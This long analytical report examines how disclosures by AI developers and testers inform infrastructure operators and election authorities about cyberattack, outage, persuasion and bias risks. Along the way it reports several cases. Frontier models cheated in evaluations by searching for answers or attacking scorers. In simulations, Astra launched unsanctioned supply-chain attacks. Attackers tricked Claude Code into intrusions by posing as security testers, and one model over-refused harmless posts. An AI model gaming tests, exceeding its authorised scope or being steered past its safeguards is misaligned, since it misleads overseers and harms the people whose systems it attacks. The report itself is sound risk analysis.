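The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, publishes some of the most useful results. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering unfamiliar programs. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

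AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

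Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 out of 10, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. Applying the same calculation to four results gives:

| Model | Finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
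|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 1 of 10 | under 1% to 45% |

The rise from three successes to six does not establish that Mythos became twice as good in a month. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in twenty attempts would still be split between them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of a real improvement. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

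Uncertainty about the success rate also makes the cost of a successful attack uncertain. That cost is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so if an attempt costs $100, the April result is consistent with anything from about $150 to $1,500 per success. $150 is a tiny fraction of what 20 hours of expert work would cost, while $1,500 may not be much cheaper than hiring the expert.

An operator should look at the average number of steps completed as well as the completion rate. An attacker who gets stuck at step 22 may already have passwords worth selling, even though the attempt counts as a failure in the completion rate.

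The date and version of the tested model matter too. Anthropic gave its partners the stronger checkpoint, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Developers have some room under SB 53 to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so an operator could be reading about a weaker version than the one in use.

Test scores can also understate or overstate the danger a model poses. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. But models also cheat in tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that scores them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model checked had tried to cheat, and The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Successful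 cheating would make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI reads the transcripts by hand to prevent this and knows of no cheating that it missed in its published results. Scores from testers that don't describe such a check deserve less trust.

### From a simulated network to a real utility

AISI's ranges have no security staff or defensive software, and models face no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Their designers also made sure that a route to the target exists. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, and said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

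That conclusion is more worrying for utilities such as small water companies, many of which have no full-time security staff and may have networks much like the range. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes some of the weaknesses in such exercises, including factory-set passwords on network equipment and the same password on several services. In one exercise with no defender, Opus 4.6 took just over four hours to gain full control of 11 of the 13 machines it found. A utility can check for password weaknesses like these without knowing anything about AI.

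A large grid operator with a monitoring team can learn from the range that a model is able to plan and carry out a long attack, but not whether its own team would notice in time. It also shouldn't use the 30% success rate to predict the outcome of repeated attacks on itself. In the range, five attempts at that rate give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), but on a real network, the first failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. The attacker can avoid this by trying five different utilities instead, which is one reason for operators to warn one another quickly.

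Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. When Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April, AISI warned against treating the result as reassuring, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the part of the test that involved industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint's success a month later supported that warning. It still doesn't establish that a model could damage a real plant, where ageing equipment, safety valves and staff who can intervene by hand would also be obstacles.

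AISI plans cyber ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. As of 26 October 2026, no title or summary on its blog had announced a result from one. Until such results appear, public evidence will remain most limited on whether AI models can breach systems whose defenders detect and respond to attacks, which is the question well-defended operators care about most.

### When open models will catch up

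Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer ban attackers from using it, so defenders have only until open models catch up with closed ones to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

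Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon did better. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it, and it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) nevertheless describes a wide gap between it and the most capable American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. It also failed all 41 tasks that involved turning a known browser flaw into full control of the program, while the best models succeeded in about half. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, suggests that open models are limited more by unreliability over long operations than by a lack of knowledge.

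The models also differ in price. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so its cost per success could be much higher than its cost per attempt. But a cheap, mediocre model may be enough for an attacker who only wants to find the weakest of a thousand utilities.

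An operator can use the delay to estimate roughly when a comparable open model will arrive. OpenAI announced the release terms for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would put such a model between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will match the recent big jumps. The pace at the frontier is also uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months, which is less than threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both trends.

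### OpenAI's warnings, from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI grades its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. A "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks at scale, and "Critical" is the level above. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and described its approach as precautionary. The label meant that OpenAI could not confidently place the model below the High threshold, not that tests had shown the model to be above it.

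OpenAI issued the next warning before Astra was on sale. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says OpenAI had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation. OpenAI wrote that Astra, if suitably equipped and connected, could find unknown flaws by itself and turn them into working attacks on many "well-protected systems".

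Defenders thus had 25 days between the first warning and the confirmation. A utility could use that time to test its backups, close remote connections it doesn't need and bring forward its software updates. It could do little about a power station's control system, which engineers may only be able to update during a planned shutdown. A designation also includes no specific flaw for a utility to fix.

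The restricted release was probably more useful than the warning. OpenAI limited who could use Astra's strongest cyber tools, which delays attackers while selected defenders search their own software for vulnerabilities. It had already launched a pilot of vetted access, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on the day of the first High designation, and offered $10 million in credits to people building defensive tools. How much this helps a particular utility depends on whether it, or the company that makes its equipment, is given access.

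Outside testing gives a more mixed picture of the danger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not observe it successfully attacking fully hardened targets. Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack of one type, compared with 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. If that score reflects how well a model avoids detection, monitoring may be holding up better than other defences. OpenAI's "well-protected" and Irregular's "fully hardened" don't necessarily contradict each other, but an operator can't tell whether either term describes its own network without knowing which defences the testers had in mind.

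A utility that lets Astra work inside its own systems has a different concern, that the model may exceed its instructions. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra keeps to its authorised scope better than Sol did, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. AISI found in September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave well in ordinary coding and badly in a hacking exercise. AISI's finding is more relevant to a utility that plans to use Astra as a security tester.

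### What accounts of real attacks add

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. They told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points per campaign. Some passwords that Claude reported finding did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

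An operator learns from the report who is attacking, what they want, how they get past the safeguards and where the model fails. Tests on a cyber range could not have supplied this information. The report is also evidence that human direction matters in practice, although the American states' definition of catastrophic risk excludes attacks with meaningful human oversight.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that others could check little of the account. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that useful threat intelligence covers the attackers, their methods, the flaws they exploit and "indicators of compromise". Indicators are traces, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, that other organisations can search for in their own records.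 Anthropic described the attackers and their methods but published no indicators. It also had to correct an early figure of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The missing indicators might have been of limited use, because the group relied mainly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools and attackers can change server addresses quickly. Anthropic also said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities. The criticism is still fair of the 80 to 90% figure, because only Anthropic could see the conversations it came from. A national agency could reasonably use the report to decide that AI-run intrusions deserve more attention, but a bank's security team would have found little in it to search for on its own network.

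This weakness affects later assessments too. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks had grown, citing security analyses by the AI companies themselves. Even several such analyses aren't independent confirmation if nobody outside the companies can examine the data.

More recent cases come closer to public services. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes two from July 2026. JadePuffer was the first documented case of a language model running an entire ransomware operation, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. In the other case, someone used an open-source agent program to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance without step-by-step human control. In the Monterrey intrusion earlier that year, an outside firm recovered the attacker's files, which gave utilities more concrete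 information than a developer's summary. Developers' threat reports will probably cover a shrinking share of attacks as criminals move to open models, which developers can't monitor.

### When the model fails and nobody attacked

Hospitals, banks and government agencies increasingly depend on a few developers' models, often through another firm's software, so an outage at one developer can interrupt many services at once. Ordinary software caused a similar disruption in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights.

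A faulty model update could spread just as fast, because customers usually run the model on the developer's servers. The developer could also reverse it faster, whereas technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Subtler faults may be harder to deal with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too flattering. If a hospital assistant began agreeing too readily with doctors, it would keep running, so the fault wouldn't trigger an outage alarm.

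Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that the market already deals with outages, because developers lose revenue and customers when they happen. They worry more about secret tampering. In their hypothetical scenario for 2028, foreign spies corrupt the training of a popular coding agent, which then plants subtle flaws in American software for nine months undetected. Every system updated in that time becomes suspect. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of several sizes.

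Their confidence in the market seems too high for infrastructure. A developer loses revenue during an outage, but the harm from a delayed operation or a missed benefit payment falls on other people. Competition also can't reveal when different products depend on the same model. A hospital may buy scheduling software from one firm and a records assistant from another, and learn only during an outage that both run on the same model.

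The frontier AI laws do little about outages of AI services. An outage is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws, even if it closes a hospital. Most outages also end within hours, so they don't count as irreversible disruption under the EU's AI Act. The Act treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign that a model has a high impact on the market, but it counts a power grid operator the same as a small shop. Developers publish status pages and sometimes explain their outages, but these laws don't require them to.

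Financial regulators have gone further. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on, and then supervise those suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. In the United States, bank regulators require certain suppliers to notify affected banks when a service fails.

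| | Frontier AI laws | Financial-sector rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who depends on the supplier? | No list of critical customers | EU firms' registers of contracts, which authorities can compare |
| Must the supplier warn customers of an outage? | No | In the US, as soon as possible if it is likely to disrupt banks' services for four hours or more |
| Must customers plan for losing the supplier? | No | EU firms need exit plans for services that support critical functions |

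The registers start with customers, who know which of their services are critical, so an AI developer doesn't have to guess which of its users matter. The same method could work for hospitals and utilities, though small ones would need a simple form. It would also have to cover suppliers' suppliers, or it would miss the hospital's two products. Restrictions on dangerous models make such a register more useful. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, which would stop tasks running through its programming interface, including work unrelated to security. A safeguard that protects an operator from attackers can therefore also cause an outage if the operator depends on the model.

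### Warning defenders without helping attackers

If a developer announces that its model can break into a certain make of pump controller, the news helps both the utilities that need to protect it and the attackers looking for a target. Security researchers have argued about this problem since long before AI. Some favour full disclosure, which means publishing flaws at once to force manufacturers to act. Others favour coordinated disclosure, which means telling the manufacturer privately and publishing after allowing time for a repair. Happe and colleagues believe that AI agents favour attackers in the short term, because the cost of attacks falls faster than the cost of defences. This strengthens the case for coordination, particularly for industrial equipment. Many researchers wait 90 days before publishing, but a power station may have no planned shutdown in that time to install the repair.

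However, the dangerous details are limited to specific flaws and working methods for getting round safeguards. An attacker gains little from reading that a model finished a test in 3 of 10 attempts, since anyone with access to the model can try it, while a utility that can't run such tests gains a lot. The same is true of costs, the number of attempts and the defences present in the test. A developer that withholds its scores on grounds of public safety should have to explain how an attacker could use them.

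Staged disclosure puts this distinction into practice. A developer whose model finds a flaw in a pump controller would first tell the manufacturer and a national agency. The developer would then warn the utilities that own the controller and advise them on how to shield it until a repair is ready. It would publish the technical details last, though it could publish the overall test results from the start. The middle stage is difficult because thousands of utilities can't all keep a secret. The warning to them should therefore describe the protective step and include as little as possible about the flaw.

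Vetted access lets defenders use a powerful model before everyone else. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in this way after claiming that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues for access that is wider than a few selected organisations but short of unrestricted release, because defence depends on a wide range of people. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and few could use such a model even if a developer gave them access, so giving it to their equipment makers and security contractors would protect more people. Rules that are too strict can also hinder defensive research. Happe and colleagues recall that a 2013 international agreement on exporting hacking tools hindered researchers sharing flaws across borders, and that governments later narrowed it.

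Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the US Department of Homeland Security, in which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange warnings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended a similar centre in July 2025 that would also serve critical infrastructure. Without that wider membership, the centre would leave out the people who operate infrastructure such as water systems. The centre could pass warnings to existing bodies such as WaterISAC, which relayed the Monterrey findings to water utilities within a day. Developers would need assurance that what they share won't reach competitors. A company in Anthropic's position could then send its indicators to the operators able to search for them, without revealing them to attackers through publication.

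## Using disclosures to judge threats to elections and public debate

Developers' disclosures are less useful to an election authority than to a water utility. A utility can compare a model's results in a hacking test with its own defences, but nobody can rerun an election without chatbots to measure their effect. Election harms also fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so most of what American developers publish about them is voluntary.

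AI could distort an election in at least three ways. A covert campaign could use a model to write posts, articles and forged documents. A chatbot could change voters' minds in conversation with them. Or a model could give slanted answers to millions of people looking for information, either by accident or because of instructions that users never see.

| | What the developer can observe | What it may publish | What it usually keeps back |
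|---|---|---|---|
| Covert campaigns | Prompts, uploaded files and account details | Accounts of selected operations | Operators' names, most prompts, the number of accounts it checked |
| Persuasion | Whole conversations, but not what users believed before or did afterwards | Rules on political use; sometimes test results | How often such conversations happen; assessments it gives the EU's AI Office |
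| Slant and hidden instructions | The instructions, every change to them, and answers across all users | Principles for the model's behaviour; sometimes instructions and bias tests | Many instructions, and when and why it changed them |

### How developers make threat reports

A threat report starts with monitoring. Myers describes how software at OpenAI's election centre flags suspicious prompts, which staff then examine. If the operators meant the material for a social network, OpenAI alerts the network.

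Investigators then try to establish what the operators did outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website published copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI arranged its findings under four headings: actor, AI activity, non-AI activity and impact. The section on non-AI activity keeps readers from attributing the whole campaign to the model, which wrote only part of the material.

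OpenAI rates an operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far the operation spreads. Operations in the lowest categories stay on social media. An operation reaches category 4 when mainstream media carry its material, 5 when prominent people amplify it, and 6 when it leads to a policy response or a call for violence. Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* reports that OpenAI put an Iranian operation in category 4 and the Russian operation in Latin America in category 5. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized online outlets. Because the scale measures only spread, a high rating doesn't establish that an operation changed anyone's mind.

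Readers have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI did not name the operators, and tportal's *ChatGPT korišten za prikrivene kampanje?* points out that OpenAI's claims about their origin rest on its own internal analysis. HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked one group to a private Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients, but could not directly attribute the tariff cartoons.

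OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this debate, because it needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. To its credit, its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that the operation had not created the debate, and the company judged that both campaigns had little or no effect. Officials reading such a report should still take care not to dismiss a genuine local complaint because a covert campaign repeated it.

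### Why threat reports cannot give a rate

In October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted more than 20 operations since January. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI says bad actors are using its platform to disrupt elections* notes that the company called its report a "snapshot". The total included cyber operations, so it was not a count of attempts to influence elections. Even a clean count would depend on several things that outsiders don't know:

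reported campaigns = all campaigns × share using the developer's model × share detected × share published

Suppose 100 covert campaigns target an election and half of them use ChatGPT. If OpenAI detects 40% of those and publishes half of what it detects, it reports 10 campaigns. It would also report 10 if there were 20 campaigns, all using ChatGPT, and it detected half and published all it detected. An election official who reads about 10 campaigns can't tell whether there were 20 or 100. If the reported number doubles the next year, there may be twice as many campaigns, or OpenAI may have become better at finding them. To work out a rate, the official would need to know how many accounts OpenAI examined and what share of campaigns it missed.

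The campaigns that developers catch may also differ from those they miss. The Russian operatives in Latin America gave themselves away by drafting memos in ChatGPT, and tportal reports that some of the operators in the June case uploaded documents on how to shape public opinion. More careful operators would leave fewer traces, or run an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI has repeatedly found that operations reach few people, which may be partly because it catches the careless ones. The bias could also run the other way, since a campaign that gets into newspapers is easier to notice. Even then, detection can be slow, as with the invented Iranian journalists, who had been publishing since July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI's report.

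Developers could roughly estimate their detection rate by having contractors run imitation influence campaigns without warning the investigators, then measuring the share they caught. Another method, which biologists use to count animals, estimates the total number of campaigns by comparing two separate lists. If OpenAI finds 20 campaigns, a social network finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 10, or 60. This assumes that the two companies search independently. If they tip each other off, more campaigns appear on both lists and the estimate is too low.

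### What emerged about the 2026 midterms

When Myers wrote about OpenAI's election centre, the company had not disclosed any operation aimed at the midterms. It may have found none or still been investigating. Anthropic had set up its own "war room" for the first time.

Officials learned more from other sources. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, but their efforts appeared minimal. There was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, found three China-linked groups of accounts on X that drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, cautioned that some operations may have gone unnoticed and others ended quietly.

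The most visible use of AI was in open campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, most of them from Republican sponsors. Campaigns spent more than $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 on such advertising in 2024. One advertisement showed James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, but that doesn't establish how many votes the advertisement lost him. Because these advertisements ran in public, researchers could count them and an election authority could find them without a developer's help.

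### Testing models with real propaganda

A benchmark can measure how often a model agrees to write propaganda when asked, which threat reports can't. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Language models extract the claims, score how harmful each would be if many people believed it, and check each against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The team then samples 50 harmful claims a week, leaving out any that the check finds true.

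Each model receives four requests to write something in support of each claim. The simplest is for a social media post, while others cast the model as a news influencer or an advocacy campaigner. None mentions propaganda. A separate model judges the answers, counting the tested model as having complied if it repeats the claim or makes it worse, and as not having complied if it refuses, leaves the claim out or removes most of the harmful content. On a sample of answers, the judge and human reviewers agreed 92% of the time.

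Across 17 models from eight developers, the share of answers that did not comply ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%. But a model may refuse because it recognises propaganda or because it avoids politics altogether. Quelle and colleagues therefore ran two further tests, one with 50 harmless political facts (such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics) and one with 50 well-documented facts that are critical of China. The table gives the share of requests with which seven of the models complied:

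| Model | Claims from state campaigns | Harmless facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku did best against propaganda, but part of its score reflects general caution, since it also added unwanted advice about journalism to harmless posts. Kimi K3 was fairly reluctant to write propaganda, but it was just as reluctant to write accurate posts about the Tiananmen massacre or the detention of Uyghurs. Its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of 200 such requests before they reached the model. Ministral 14B barely distinguished between propaganda and harmless facts, and in 62% of its answers about state campaigns it made the claim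 worse, for example by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post, but it toned down the claim about a third of the time and never made one worse.

The requests were all in English, and safeguards are often weaker in other languages. The benchmark measures whether models will write propaganda, not how it affects readers or how likely a developer is to notice the account and ban it. The results suggest which models a propagandist would choose. The Ministral models are small and their weights are public, so a campaign that ran one on its own computers would never appear in a developer's threat report.

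### Persuasion in conversation

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since found that AI can be more persuasive than human experts. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first version June 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

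In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every shift against that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
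|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI beat the debaters even though they chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

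The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). An election authority therefore can't count on voters to notice when a persuasive chatbot is wrong.

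In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p over the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the charity experiment.

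These numbers don't translate directly into votes. A two-point shift on a scale of agreement is not a swing of two percentage points in the vote, and the experiments covered policies rather than candidates. The participants had also agreed to join a paid study, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes. But an effect that fades over months could still matter if the conversation happened the week before an election.

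A developer has transcripts of real political conversations but not the opinion ratings or control group that this study used. It could run a similar experiment before each release and publish the average shift in opinion, the share of false claims and the effect of limiting reply length. Shorter replies removed the AI's advantage in this study, so the developer could also use the experiment to check whether a possible safeguard works.

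### Which frameworks still track persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. After testing GPT-4o in 2024, the company rated its persuasive ability as borderline medium. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, explaining that the framework was for a narrower set of severe harms. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

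By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The company said the threshold built on its research into how AI models manipulate people. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has had risk tiers for harmful manipulation since March 2026.

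OpenAI had a reasonable case for treating persuasion differently from biological weapons. The effects of persuasion seem to fade, and a persuasive chatbot can't kill thousands of people in one incident. But OpenAI's alternative relies heavily on catching people who misuse its products, and the public learns what it finds mainly through threat reports, which have gaps. Misuse investigations would also miss a chatbot that persuades people in ordinary conversations without anyone planning it.

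OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it must still assess harmful manipulation, but it reports the results to the AI Office in confidence. Election authorities may therefore know less about how persuasive OpenAI's latest models are than they could have known about GPT-4o in 2024.

### Slant and hidden instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on X, even when users asked about unrelated subjects. A day later, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Users had noticed the problem within hours because the answers were so out of place, but they would have been much less likely to notice an instruction that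 made Grok slightly favour one party.

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders look for the subtler kind of slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the published prompt for X's "Explain this post" feature on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, then removed its four guidelines one at a time. Overall, Grok backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones by 24 percentage points, and the guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives" accounted for about 20 of those points. Without that guideline, the remaining slant was too small to distinguish from chance. Few readers of the prompt would have guessed that this guideline would affect answers about abortion, so publishing a prompt is most useful when outsiders can also run experiments with it.

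A published prompt does not show whether a model acquired a slant in training, and the model's stated opinions are a poor guide to it. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared models' stated opinions with the slant in the models' edits of people's posts and found a correlation of only 0.41. Models that expressed favourable opinions of atheism tended to edit posts against it. A developer could therefore publish reassuring results from a test of its model's stated opinions and miss a slant in its editing.

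Even a small slant could matter if it spreads. In the simplest version of the team's mathematical model, everyone's posts pass through the same AI, and people influence one another equally:

long-run shift in average opinion = one-off shift × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

Here λ is how firmly people hold their original views, from 0 to 1, and m is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the AI's editing. If λ is 0.2 and m is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, so a slant of one point eventually moves average opinion by nearly three points. In simulations on a real network of Twitter users, the multiplier reached 8.9. These results depend on assumptions about how people influence one another, but they are a reason to take a slant seriously even if it looks small in a single answer.

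The results of developers' own bias tests depend on what the developer counts as bias. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias, which still allows for up to 100,000 biased answers in every billion. An outside audit can apply a different definition. For *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton researchers recruited 167 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and sent political questions through the users' own accounts. They asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated how far each answer favoured either party.

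The researchers ran the same audit before the midterms and about a week afterwards. When users gave a priority and asked which candidate suited it, ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers after the vote, compared with 2 of 576 before it. Most of these answers favoured Democrats. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information, but none did afterwards.

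Both changes may have an innocent explanation. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* describes the Democracy Works partnership as a way to give people information about registration and polling places, which is little use after an election. The researchers also had to reword some questions in the past tense, and ChatGPT may give advice more freely when it can no longer affect a vote. The audit can show that ChatGPT's behaviour changed, but only OpenAI can explain why. A dated public log of changes to how ChatGPT answers election questions would let outsiders tell deliberate changes from accidental ones.

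Turning memory on also changed ChatGPT's answers by more than they normally vary when a question is repeated. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, though after the election this lean was too weak to be statistically clear. A developer that tests only new accounts would miss this effect. The findings are preliminary, and one of the judges was an OpenAI model.

### What companies tell investors

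Securities law also requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to tell investors about any risk that could materially affect their business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harm that AI does to other people.

They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. Two Claude models sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and human coders who checked samples mostly agreed with them. For 1,901 incidents, the team could compare the company's filings from before and after the event:

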